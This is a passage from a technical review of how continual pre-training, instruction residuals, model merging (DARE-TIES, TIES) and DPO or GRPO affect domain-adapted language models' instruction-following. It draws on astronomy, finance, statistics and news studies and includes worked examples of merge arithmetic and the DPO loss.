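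Adding the residual also seems to have made the problem worse. After a billion tokens of news, the gap between loose and strict scores was 8 points in the base model and 24 in the combined model. When the team added Llama 3.1's residual to the Llama 3 base model without any news training, there was no gap. The problem therefore arises when the residual is added to a base model that news training has changed. A short round of SFT on correctly formatted answers might fix it, but Jindal and colleagues didn't try this.

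### Whether the models learned the news

In Jindal and colleagues' tests, adding the residual restored most of the models' general skills. But the researchers never asked the models about the news articles, so the tests don't show how much news the models learned or how much of it they kept after the residual was added.

Fleshman and Van Durme had tested this a few months earlier with the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They trained both on news articles from 2020 and asked 21,681 questions about those articles. They also asked unrelated questions from a standard set, to see what the models had forgotten. The training used DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Each cell gives the score on the news questions, then on the unrelated ones, measured as the percentage of the reference answer that appears in the model's response:

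| Model | Original assistant | Assistant trained on news | News-trained base plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 33 / 46 | 38 / 39 | 46 / 52 |
| Gemma, 7B | 20 / 26 | 31 / 26 | 33 / 26 |
| Mistral, 7B | 29 / 33 | 36 / 27 | 37 / 37 |

Starting from the base model worked better in all three cases, though for Gemma and Mistral the advantage on news questions was only one or two points. On a stricter measure, which requires the whole reference answer to appear, Llama's combined model scored 27% on news questions, against 22% for the instruction-tuned model trained directly on news. On unrelated questions, the combined model matched the original instruction-tuned model at 34%, while the one trained directly on news fell to 22%.

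Part of the advantage may come from another choice. Fleshman and Van Durme added both the news training and the residual at half strength:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+0.5\,(\text{change from news})+0.5\,r$$

They found that halving the residual improved Llama's answers to the unrelated questions even without any news training. They suspect that instruction tuning makes some knowledge from pre-training harder to access. They didn't halve the residual in the assistants they trained directly on the news, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Halving the residual may also weaken instruction-following, which the question sets don't measure. Cao and colleagues varied the strength of Llama 3's residual between 0.5 and 1.5 and found that most of the general scores changed slowly and peaked near full strength.

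Of the studies here, only the one by Cao and colleagues measures both new knowledge and IFEval after continual pre-training. They trained Llama 3.1's base models on a single invented document about a neuroscientist, Dr. Fantasy, then added the residual. The original instruction-tuned models answered none of 60 questions about him correctly, while the new models answered 76.7% correctly. IFEval scores rose slightly, from 71.5% to 73.9% for the 8B model and from 87.7% to 90.8% for the 70B model.

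The smaller model nevertheless lost 9 points on one programming test and 11 on a test of writing calls to software tools, which requires an exact format. The larger model lost 1 and 4. Training on one short document is also a very mild form of CPT, so the result shows that a residual can coexist with new facts, but not how well it works after training on a whole field.

### Would ordinary fine-tuning do as well?

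Jindal and colleagues report that CPT on the base model followed by instruction tuning preserves both domain knowledge and instruction-following, but their tables include no model trained this way. Every model they report as recovering instruction-following after CPT had the residual added. The appendix estimates the cost of instruction tuning but describes no training run. The experiment therefore supports starting from the base model when the residual is added after CPT, but provides no evidence for doing so when SFT follows.

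*Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), a blog post by Jindal, estimates that ordinary instruction tuning takes nearly 2,000 times the computation of the residual approach, but this ratio depends heavily on how much data is assumed. The calculation in the appendix divides the computation needed to train on 25 million examples of 8,192 tokens each by that needed for CPT on 100 million tokens. With a billion tokens of news, the ratio would be about 200. It would be lower still with typical instruction data, since most examples are much shorter than 8,192 tokens and a domain team would use far fewer of them. If the 80,000 examples in Huang and colleagues' experiment averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would cover 40 million tokens, less than the smallest of the news runs. The residual approach certainly takes less computation, since it needs only arithmetic on stored weights,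 but its main attraction for a small team is that it carries over the results of training the team could never reproduce.

Huang and colleagues ran SFT from both starting points, and their Llama 2 chat model did slightly better, contrary to the Samsung advice. But the base model did better still, and was safer, when they added the chat vector after fine-tuning it. On prompts about crime, 14.5% of the retrained chat model's answers were unsafe, compared with 2.5% for the base model with the vector. For insults, the rates were 13.0% and 7.5%. The chat model had evidently lost some of Meta's safety training, which the vector added to the base model.

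A team that can do extensive post-training may not need to worry about whether it starts from the base model or the instruction-tuned one. *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a large scientific model that handles text and images, compared the two before choosing one. It reports that an instruction-tuned start was acceptable after SFT and reinforcement learning, and better in certain domains where the original post-training had added a lot.

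They had also worried that an instruction-tuned model would give less varied answers, leaving reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose between. They measured variety as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more continuations. On a set of mathematics prompts, entropy was 0.15 when they started from the instruction-tuned model and 0.19 when they started from the base model, a difference they expected to manage by adjusting the training settings. Their post-training included reinforcement learning on instructions that a program could check, so they were teaching instruction-following again anyway.

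The choice therefore depends on what training follows the domain training. A team that plans a modest round of SFT has reason to keep the developer's instruction training, either by starting from the instruction-tuned model or by adding the residual later. If both original models are available, adding the residual has produced better results so far.

### Other versions and smaller models

Jindal and colleagues also moved residuals between releases of the same model family, without any news training. Llama 3.1's residual raised the Llama 3 base model to 37.5% on strict prompt-level IFEval, slightly above Llama 3's own assistant. Llama 3's residual raised the Llama 3.1 base model to 29.4%, six points below the Llama 3.1 assistant. Cao and colleagues also tried this second combination. At 8 billion weights it scored 72.3%, against 71.5% for the Llama 3.1 assistant, but at 70 billion it scored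 about four points below the assistant. The older residual greatly improved the newer base model in both studies, though the size of the effect differed, perhaps because the teams ran the test differently.

The transfers achieved little with Qwen models of 1.5 billion parameters. Adding Qwen2.5's residual to the Qwen2 base model raised its score from 14.1% to 14.2%, while Qwen2's own instruction-tuned model scored 15.7%. Adding Qwen2's residual to the Qwen2.5 base model raised its score from 17.7% to 18.9%, compared with 22.0% for Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned model. The residuals had little improvement to transfer because the instruction-tuned models scored only a few points higher than their base models on this test. Jindal and colleagues say the method's value for small models remains uncertain.

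The residual also worked on Llama3-DocChat, a version of the Llama 3 base model that the chip company Cerebras had fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. Adding Llama 3's residual raised its IFEval score from 20.9% to 32.9%, and Llama 3.1's raised it to 39.7%. Strict GSM8K rose from 56.9% to 77.5% with the Llama 3 residual, so this model, whose domain training had used questions and answers, kept its answer format. Scores on two common-sense tests fell by about two to five points. *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* reports that the residuals did not harm DocChat's ability to answer questions about documents, but the paper's results don't include such questions.

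The later workshop version, *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, extends the evaluation to Llama and Qwen models under domain shifts of up to a billion tokens. It reports that residuals preserve instruction-following while the models continue to learn the domain. Jindal's post describes the recovery as nearly complete and sometimes better than the original. It also lists Gaia, a 4-billion-weight Brazilian Portuguese model built on Google's Gemma 3, as an example of the method in use. When Jindal wrote the post in October 2025, making residuals work without loss in models with 1.5 billion weights or fewer was still a goal.

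### Transplanting a skill learned by reinforcement learning

An instruction residual combines all of a developer's post-training. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, isolated the part due to reinforcement learning and moved it to models that had learned different documents. The skill they wanted was answering questions from memory, without the document in the prompt. Their procedure has four steps:

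1. Fine-tune a model on a set of source documents.
2. Train it further by reinforcement learning to answer questions about them.
3. Subtract the weights after step 1 from the weights after step 2, which gives a skill vector.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on new documents, then add the skill vector.

They repeated the first three steps on a second batch of documents, carrying the vector forward, so that it would depend less on any one batch.

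They tested the method on short encyclopedia passages, using Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. When the model learned one passage at a time, the vector raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%. The gain fell to 8.1 points with 200 passages and 5.8 with 2,067. In both larger runs, training on study material written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, did about as well as the vector.

For software tools, the team derived the vector from film-related tools and added it to models trained on tools in 20 other categories. Average success rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, with a gain in every category.

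Tang and colleagues then varied the order of the steps on ten long documents, and also ran reinforcement learning directly on those documents for comparison:

| Training | Accuracy on questions about the documents (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the documents only | 32.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on other documents, then fine-tuning on these | 30.3 |
| Skill vector added before the fine-tuning | 36.5 |
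| Skill vector added after the fine-tuning | 44.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then 25 steps of reinforcement learning on these documents | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then 100 steps of reinforcement learning on these documents | 46.2 |

The second row resembles training an instruction-tuned model on news, because the model already has the skill and learning new text destroys it. Adding the vector after the new text has been learned avoids that, as adding the residual did for Llama 3. The last row compares a transplanted skill with one trained in place, which the Samsung study did not do. Training in place scored 1.6 points higher but took 91 minutes per document on eight high-end processors. The transplant needed no reinforcement learning on the new documents, although the team had to run it once on the source documents.

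Tang and colleagues explain the result by comparing the directions in which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning move the weights. The cosine similarity between the two changes was about −0.002, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and they conclude that knowledge and skill occupy separate parts of the weight space. But two rounds of fine-tuning on different documents had a similarity of only 0.03, which is also close to a right angle. The order of training is stronger evidence that the skill can be moved. The study didn't include IFEval or a similar test, so whether general instruction-following would also transfer is unknown.

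### Both original models must be available

Computing the residual requires the weights of both the original base model and the assistant made from it. These two models and the domain model must also have the same architecture and vocabulary, so that each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the others. Zhang and colleagues designed IKnow for cases where the developer has withheld the base model's or the assistant's weights.

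Jindal and colleagues add the residual to a domain-trained base model. They didn't test adding it to an assistant damaged by CPT, which still contains part of its instruction training, so adding the whole residual would apply some of that training twice. A team that has already trained the assistant on its documents would therefore have to repeat the domain training on the base model to use their method as it stands, even if it has all the original weights. Otherwise, it can fine-tune the damaged assistant or merge it with an undamaged one. Developers of astronomy, materials-science and clinical models have used techniques such as DARE-TIES and SLERP for this kind of merging.

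## Astronomy models: supervised fine-tuning by a small group, then merging

AstroMLab, a group of astronomers and computer scientists, builds astronomy assistants from Meta's Llama base models. It trains a base model on astronomical literature and then uses SFT to teach it to answer requests, without any preference training. Since the training starts from a base model, the useful comparison is with Meta's own assistant built from the same model.

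### What 30,000 examples achieved

In *AstroMLab 2*, Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama 2 70B base model on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of astronomy papers. They then fine-tuned the resulting model, AstroLLaMA-2-70B, on about 30,000 conversations. GPT-4 generated a third of these from astronomy abstracts, and the rest came from general conversation datasets. The team also trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on the same sections of the papers and one on summaries of whole papers, and gave both the same SFT.

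They tested the models on 4,425 multiple-choice questions drawn from review articles. Base models can't hold a conversation, so the researchers showed them two solved examples and checked which answer letter the model rated most likely to come next. They repeated this test on the fine-tuned models. They also put the questions to those models as ordinary requests, asking for an explanation and an answer in a set format. The scores are percentages:

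| Model | Base version, next letter | Assistant, next letter | Assistant, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 73.9 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| AstroLLaMA-2-70B | 76.0 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| AstroLLaMA-3-8B, trained on excerpts | 71.9 | 68.4 | 61.8 |
| AstroLLaMA-3-8B, trained on summaries | 72.3 | 70.9 | 69.0 |

After CPT, the 70B base model scored 2.1 points higher than Meta's, which suggests it had learned some astronomy. The fine-tuned version still showed that knowledge when the researchers checked only which answer letter it predicted next. But in conversation, it scored six points below Meta's assistant. Bad formatting can't explain much of this gap, because the team had GPT-4o identify the intended answer whenever a program couldn't extract it. The model chose a wrong answer more often when it had to explain itself first.

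Pan and colleagues blamed the fine-tuning dataset, which they considered too small and too general. Their SFT may also have changed the model too little, because it made only one pass through the conversations, at a learning rate about one sixty-seventh of that used for CPT. They report that other training settings didn't help but don't say which ones they tried.

The two 8B models show that the domain text also matters. With the same SFT data, the model trained on excerpts scored ten points lower in conversation than its base version did on the next-letter test, while the model trained on summaries written by language models scored only three points lower than its own base version. By contrast, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that rewritten text did more harm than the original, but they trained models that were already assistants and measured IFEval.

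### Two billion tokens of fine-tuning

The paper on AstroLLaMA-2-70B also reports that training on about 50 million questions and answers from the astronomical literature had solved the problem, and leaves the details to a later paper. In that later paper, *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy* (De Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024), the set was smaller and the problem was not entirely solved. De Haan and colleagues built their model, AstroSage, from the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion weights. For CPT they used 3.3 billion tokens from about 250,000 papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks.

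The team made most of the SFT data themselves. A language model generated over 11 million question-and-answer pairs from the papers. A language model then graded each pair on whether the answer was correct, whether the pair made sense without the source paper, whether an astronomer would care about the question, and how good the pair was overall. The team kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect grades. They added a filtered version of Infinity-Instruct-7M, a general instruction dataset, to teach the astronomy model skills such as multi-turn conversation. In other examples, the task was to summarize a paper or give details such as an author's name or the publication date.

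The full set came to about 2 billion tokens, and the team trained on it six times. This took 13,738 processor-hours, almost as much as the 14,872 for CPT. They wanted to train longer, but the Frontier supercomputer limited jobs of this size to 12 hours.

After SFT, the model recalled astronomy much better but was still somewhat weak at multi-turn conversations and at following instructions about output style. It also scored below Meta's assistant on five of six general tests, including IFEval. De Haan and colleagues think this is probably because Meta's instruction training was far more extensive than an academic group could manage.

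A comparison in their results supports this explanation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which published Infinity-Instruct, had fine-tuned the same Llama base model on that collection without any astronomy. Its model fell even further behind Meta's on IFEval than AstroSage did. The paper seems to compare it with the finished AstroSage, which also drew on Meta's model, so the result doesn't show that the astronomy data improved instruction-following. It does show that a model fine-tuned on a large public instruction set can fall well short of Meta's even without earlier domain training, so CPT may not have caused AstroSage's weakness.

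To close the gap, the team merged their fine-tuned model with Meta's assistant, weighting their own model at 75% and Meta's at 25%. The merged model recovered much of the deficit on the general tests and scored 80.9% on the astronomy questions, still eight points above Llama 3.1. It remained notably below Meta's assistant only on IFEval. The paper plots the IFEval scores in a chart but doesn't give the figures in the text.

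The team also had three evaluators compare answers to 15 cosmology questions without knowing which model produced them. The evaluators preferred the merged AstroSage's answers to those from Meta's assistant 73% of the time. Their preference could reflect better knowledge, better writing or both, and the comparison didn't test longer conversations.

### How DARE-TIES merging works

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights, but if the models have changed the same weight in opposite directions, averaging cancels part of what each learned. Prateek Yadav and colleagues proposed TIES in 2023 to deal with such conflicts. Le Yu and colleagues later proposed DARE, which randomly discards some of the changes before merging. AstroMLab used the two methods combined (DARE-TIES) for both AstroSage models.

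The method needs a reference model. For each model k in the merge, the developer chooses a share w_k and a density d_k, the fraction of that model's changes to keep. The procedure for every weight θ is:

1. Subtract the reference model's weight from each model's weight: $\delta_k=\theta_k-\theta_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Drop each difference at random with probability $1-d_k$, and divide those that remain by $d_k$. The division makes up for the dropped differences, so the average change stays the same. Write $\tilde\delta_k$ for the result, which is zero if the difference was dropped.
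3. Multiply each result by its model's share and add them up. The sign of the total, s, decides whether this weight should go up or down.
4. Discard any difference with the opposite sign, and add the rest to the reference weight:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_{k:\ \mathrm{sign}(\tilde\delta_k)=s} w_k\,\tilde\delta_k$$

Random dropping can work because fine-tuning tends to spread a skill over many small weight changes, so a model can lose some of them without losing the skill. Plain TIES keeps the largest changes instead of a random selection, doesn't rescale them, and averages those that agree in sign.

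*AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes the merge used for the 70B AstroSage. The reference is the astronomy model after CPT but before SFT. The fine-tuned astronomy model has a share of 85% and a density of 0.9, and Meta's assistant has a share of 15% and a density of 0.5. Suppose one weight is 0.500 in the reference, 0.545 in the fine-tuned model and 0.420 in Meta's assistant. The differences from the reference are +0.045 and −0.080. If both survive the random dropping, rescaling turns them into +0.050 and −0.160, and multiplying by the shares gives +0.0425 and −0.024. The total is positive, so the method discards Meta's negative difference and sets the weight to 0.5425. If step 2 had dropped the astronomy model's difference and kept Meta's, the weight would be 0.476.

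Without the random dropping and sign conflicts, the merged model would be a weighted average of the fine-tuned model and Meta's assistant, with 85% of the changes from AstroMLab's CPT and SFT and 15% of the changes from Meta's instruction training. Merging therefore slightly dilutes the domain training, whereas adding the instruction residual to a domain-trained base model keeps all the domain changes. AstroMLab had the models needed to compute the residual, but its papers don't compare the two methods.

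The 8B merge used full density, which means that it dropped nothing. Only the sign conflicts distinguished it from an average.

### Better format, same knowledge

Merging with Meta's assistant raised the 8B model's score on the astronomy questions, although Meta's assistant had less astronomy knowledge. The team suspected that merging had made the model better at answering in the required format. To check, they trained the fine-tuned, unmerged model on multiple-choice questions unrelated to astronomy, in the benchmark's output format. When they tested it with that format, it scored almost the same as the merged model.

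So the fine-tuned model already had the astronomical knowledge, but some of it didn't show in its answers because the model lacked practice with the format. Jindal and colleagues saw a similar effect in school mathematics after adding the instruction residual, and the AstroMLab control suggests that a little SFT would have helped there.

The control also shows that a model's astronomy score can rise without the model learning any astronomy. Part of any gain may come from following the test's instructions better, especially when a team compares models before and after SFT or merging.

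SFT worked here because the examples matched the skill the test required. The control covered only the test's output format, though the merged model also improved when given solved examples to imitate. The team doesn't report whether the extra training helped with multi-turn conversation or IFEval. Practice with one answer format probably wouldn't teach a model to respect a word limit or to remember a preference the user stated several turns earlier.

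### The 70-billion-weight model

For the larger AstroSage, AstroMLab started from the Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion weights and changed both stages of training. It mixed random samples of general web text into the domain text, a form of replay. For SFT it used a smaller share of its own questions and more instruction data from elsewhere. The largest component was NVIDIA's training data for its Nemotron models, which covers science, code, mathematics and general conversation and includes written-out reasoning. The team added OpenHermes 2.5, another general collection, to strengthen instruction-following. Astronomy questions made up about 30% of the data according to the text of *AstroMLab 4*, or 22% according to its chart.

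The finished model correctly answered 89.0% of a cleaned-up set of 3,846 astronomy questions, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. That put it level with the leading general models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. But de Haan and colleagues don't report IFEval or any other test of instruction-following for it. They also don't give scores for the fine-tuned model before merging, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from the better SFT data and how much from Meta's assistant.

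Even the proportions of the merge are uncertain. *AstroMLab 4* gives them as 85% and 15% and links to weights released in October 2025, but the model card for those weights, AstroMLab's *AstroSage-70B-20251009* (2025), gives 70% and 30%. Meta's model made up 25% of the team's earlier merge, so its share fell according to the paper but rose according to the card. The paper's figures are therefore not enough to conclude that better SFT data let the team rely less on Meta's model.

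The card also describes a flaw in the SFT data. Many of the astronomy answers mentioned "the article" or "the text", because a language model had generated them from a paper. As a result, AstroSage sometimes refers to a document that isn't in the conversation, though AstroMLab says this is fairly rare. Training on more data with the same flaw would reinforce the problem. For the 8B model, the team had used a language model to remove pairs that made no sense without their source, so either that filter missed many of them or the faulty pairs came from the older question set that the team added for the 70B model.

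This seems to be the group's most recent language model. *AstroMLab 5* (2025) is about summaries and concepts extracted from 400,000 papers. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026), which several AstroMLab members co-wrote, still used the October 2025 weights and left adapting stronger base models to future work.

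That study tested the models on 204 written problems from an astronomy olympiad, and GPT-5 marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The 70B AstroSage scored 33.3%, compared with 26.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant of the same size. The 8B AstroSage scored 10.1%, slightly below the 12.0% of Meta's older Llama 3 8B assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. The 8B AstroSage's clear lead on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to problems that require a worked solution. GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 70.8%. These results show that multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to the quality of a model's written answers, although Lama and colleagues measured reasoning rather than instruction-following.

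*AstroReview* (2025), which describes a system for reviewing telescope proposals, warns that too much astronomy fine-tuning can severely weaken reasoning and instruction-following, and considers the resulting models unsuitable as interactive reviewers. Without IFEval results for the 70B AstroSage, it is hard to know whether the warning applies to it.

### Merging without supervised fine-tuning

AstroMLab used merging to improve a model that had already been through SFT, while the company Arcee relied on merging alone to repair its model. Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*, trained Meta's Llama 3 70B assistant on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with a small amount of general text as replay. The version they released was trained on 20 billion tokens. After CPT,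 its scores fell on all four sets of general tests.

They then used TIES to merge the damaged model with the original assistant, giving the damaged model a weight of 0.5 in the middle layers that tapered off towards the first and last layers. Merging recovered much of the loss on all four sets of tests, though the paper shows this only in charts and doesn't give the scores in the text.

Merging undid some of the domain learning. CPT had lowered the model's perplexity on securities filings, which means it predicted their text better. Merging raised perplexity slightly, though not to its original level. CPT had also brought accuracy close to 100% on the task of labeling financial statements as premises or claims. Merging lost part of that gain but left the model well above Meta's assistant.

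However, the merged model did better than the CPT-only model on two tests of reasoning with financial figures. On one of them, which combines tables with text, CPT had brought no significant improvement until the merge. Siriwardhana and colleagues think CPT alone didn't help there because securities filings contain little material of that kind. The model could also have had the knowledge but become worse at answering questions, as in AstroMLab's control experiment. The Arcee team didn't run a similar control.

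They conclude that merging can improve instruction-following, but none of their tests measures it directly, and general test scores are a poor substitute. In AstroMLab's 8B model, merging largely closed the gap with Meta's assistant on the other general tests but left a noticeable gap on IFEval, which tests instruction-following.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind of training?

AstroMLab's three models had very different amounts of SFT:

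| | AstroLLaMA-2-70B | AstroSage 8B | AstroSage 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the SFT data | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Computing time for SFT, relative to CPT | 5% | 92% | 26% |
| Share of Meta's assistant in the merge | none | 25% | 15% (paper) or 30% (model card) |

SFT on 30,000 examples clearly failed, while SFT on 2 billion tokens left a weakness that the team called slight. This suggests that small groups fall short because they lack data and computing time. But the team also changed the base model, the domain text, the learning rate and the number of passes, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

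A large number of instruction examples is evidently not enough by itself. The Beijing academy's model was trained on a large general instruction set and had no domain training to recover from, but it still followed instructions less well than Meta's. Most of AstroMLab's 8.8 million pairs are a single factual question and a short answer. Millions more would probably teach the model more astronomy but not much about handling long conversations or unusual requests. A smaller number of varied examples may help more with those skills.

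The comparison with Meta also doesn't show whether SFT alone, at any scale, would have been enough. De Haan and colleagues attribute Meta's advantage to more extensive supervised fine-tuning. But Meta's post-training also included preference training, and merging with its assistant brings in the effects of both. The merge could therefore have added what more SFT data would have, or something that only preference training provides. AstroMLab could have distinguished between these by running DPO on the fine-tuned model and comparing its IFEval scores before and after. Arcee's team lists SFT, DPO and RLHF as the next steps for its own model.

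## A statistics model: DPO and reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

AstroMLab and Arcee both stopped before preference training. Zeng and Huang (2026) included it in *StatLLaMA* and published scores for every stage. Aiming for a small model with expert knowledge of statistics, they started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They report that DPO restored general abilities that SFT had weakened, while keeping the gains in statistics.

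They compared three training sequences. Two started from the base model and applied CPT on statistics text, then SFT and DPO. One of these added general instruction tuning between CPT and SFT. The third started from Meta's instruction-tuned model and skipped CPT, using SFT, preference training and a light final round of fine-tuning.

The team used three tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the team gave eight worked examples in each prompt. ARC has 2,357 multiple-choice questions from school science exams. The third test has 287 multiple-choice questions that the team collected from practice tests for AP Statistics, an introductory college-level course. With so few questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

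### DPO after continual pre-training

The two sequences with CPT produced these scores, in percent:

| Stage | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.9 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| CPT | 29.5 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| CPT, SFT | 33.9 | 26.1 | 43.5 |
| CPT, SFT, DPO | 27.9 | 26.5 | 43.3 |
| CPT, instruction tuning | 26.7 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
| CPT, instruction tuning, SFT | 36.5 | 25.8 | 43.5 |
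| CPT, instruction tuning, SFT, DPO | 27.0 | 26.1 | 43.2 |

CPT changed almost nothing, but it used only about 7,500 excerpts from papers and 1,200 definitions, whereas AstroMLab used some 250,000 papers. The instruction tuning was also modest, at 115,000 examples. Meta's assistant, built from the same base model, scores 64.4% on GSM8K and 37.6% on AP Statistics, far above any model in the table.

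DPO then erased SFT's entire gain in mathematics, even though half of the preference pairs were about mathematics. Zeng and Huang suggest that the first model followed instructions too poorly to learn what separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. They attribute the second failure to poorly integrated knowledge. They didn't test either explanation.

These are the study's only runs with both CPT and DPO. They started from a base model, so DPO had no earlier instruction-following to restore. The claim about restored abilities comes entirely from the third sequence, in which SFT had damaged those abilities.

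### What supervised fine-tuning cost the assistant

Zeng and Huang fine-tuned Meta's assistant in eight ways. The ingredients included GSM8K's own training problems, worked statistics problems and definitions, and 20,000 general examples. The versions differed in which of these they used, how often they repeated them and how long they trained. These are the most informative:

| Model | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
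|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| v2: everything in one mixture | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| v3.3: loss computed on prompts as well as answers | 53.6 | 41.5 | 36.8 |
| v3.4: no general examples | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| v3.5: school mathematics only, one pass | 55.1 | 39.7 | 39.9 |
| v3.6: statistics only, one pass | 58.2 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

All eight versions lost between 6 and 14 points on GSM8K. Even version 3.5, which was trained only on GSM8K's practice problems, lost nine, possibly because the solutions in that set are short and imitating them replaced the fuller working that Meta's assistant had learned to write.

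Version 3.5 also gives reason to doubt the gains in statistics. It gained 2.1 points on AP Statistics without training on any statistics material, more than half of the best version's 3.8 points. Those 3.8 points amount to 11 questions. Some of the improvement may be chance, or may come from the models getting better at returning a single letter, as the test prompt requires.

### GRPO, then DPO

The team first tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. This average serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need the extra network that standard RLHF trains to predict rewards.

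GRPO helped little. Applied to the first SFT version, it raised the GSM8K score by half a point, recovering about 8% of the drop caused by SFT. All three settings tried on the second version lowered GSM8K, by between 1.4 and 4.6 points, and one also lowered ARC by five points. No run gained more than two questions on AP Statistics.

The team then switched to DPO, using about 2,400 preference pairs on statistics, written with Google's Gemini, and as many on mathematics. The shares in this table are the shares of the loss recovered, measured against Meta's assistant:

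| SFT version | GSM8K | Share | ARC | Share | AP Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 58.5 → 57.9 | −12% | 40.4 → 40.3 | −3% | 39.7 → 40.1 |
| v3.3 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 34% | 36.8 → 41.1 | 64% | 41.5 → 41.5 |
| v3.4 | 54.6 → 59.0 | 45% | 40.6 → 41.8 | 40% | 41.1 → 41.5 |

The results support the claim that DPO kept the domain skill, since no AP Statistics score changed by more than one question. "Restored" is too strong a word for the other skills. DPO recovered less than half of the loss in mathematics, and only for the two versions that SFT had damaged most. All three models finished between 57% and 59% on GSM8K, a range the gentler SFT versions had already reached without DPO. Half of the DPO pairs covered mathematics, so the GSM8K gains may also reflect new training in the subject. Version 3.3's gain of more than four points on ARC is better evidence of a general recovery, because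 none of the pairs came from school science.

Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO consistently outperformed GRPO, but they compared the two only on version 2, where neither helped. DPO did less harm there than any of the three GRPO settings. They did not try GRPO on versions 3.3 and 3.4, the two that DPO improved.

The last stage fine-tuned the DPO-trained version 3.4 for 150 steps on answers from a statistics forum and questions built from a database of statistical concepts. The finished StatLLaMA scored 58.8% on GSM8K and 41.5% on AP Statistics. Its ARC score fell back to 40.6%, the same as before DPO. A full pass through the same data would have left GSM8K lower, at 56.3%.

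None of the three tests measures instruction-following directly. The closest evidence is a single published example, in which the prompt lists four assumptions of linear regression and asks for the assumptions in that source. StatLLaMA returned those four, while Meta's assistant added three more, with a note that the source didn't contain them.

### A worked example of the DPO loss

The DPO formula helps to explain why the repair was partial. Take one preference pair with β = 0.1. Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin and the loss are

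$$0.1\times\left(2-(-1)\right)=0.3,\qquad -\log\sigma(0.3)=-\log(0.574)\approx 0.55$$

The margin is zero at the start of training, so the loss is 0.69. If the two log-ratios are −4 and −7 instead, the margin is still 0.3 and the loss is still 0.55, but the preferred answer has become about 55 times less likely than it was at the start. The lost probability may go to answers outside the pair. Developers often add an SFT term on the preferred answers to prevent this.

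The loss also doesn't measure skills that the pairs don't involve. If all the pairs concern statistics and mathematics, training on them doesn't directly correct a model that has stopped following word limits. The model may still improve at this, because changes to shared weights affect other behaviour, but it can also get worse for the same reason.

### Which model serves as the reference

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model at the end of SFT. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on questions about company filings, froze a copy as the reference, and trained the model further with DPO. Because DPO penalizes moving away from the reference, it penalized moving away from the domain model.

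Suppose a model can answer a request in only two ways, with bullet points or without. The original assistant used bullet points 80% of the time, and domain training cut this to 10%. The developer then runs DPO on pairs in which the bulleted answer is preferred exactly half the time. The average loss is lowest when the margin is zero, which happens when the model has the same odds between the two answers as the reference model. The share of bulleted answers therefore stays at 10% if the reference is the domain model, but returns to 80% if the reference is the original assistant.

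When the preference pairs clearly favour bullet points, DPO makes bullet points more common with either reference model. The choice of reference model therefore matters most for behaviour that the pairs don't cover or conflict on, which includes much of what makes an assistant useful. The KL penalty in RLHF works in a similar way on the answers the model itself writes.

The original assistant gives a low probability to facts it never learned, so using it as the reference also works against the new domain knowledge.

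### CapTrack: recovery with the original model as reference

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) at Thomson Reuters measured instruction-following directly and, unusually, used the original assistant as the DPO reference. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal and medical material, using SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO. The SFT set had 60,000 examples and the DPO set had 126,000 pairs, and both mixed domain and general material.

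CapTrack combines 28 existing tests and sorts what they measure into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model is able to do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as how often it refuses, how much it includes and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out a request. This group contains IFEval and FollowBench, another test of instruction-following, as well as tests of output format, tool use, long documents and conversations with several turns.

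Results are percentage changes relative to the original model, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10%.

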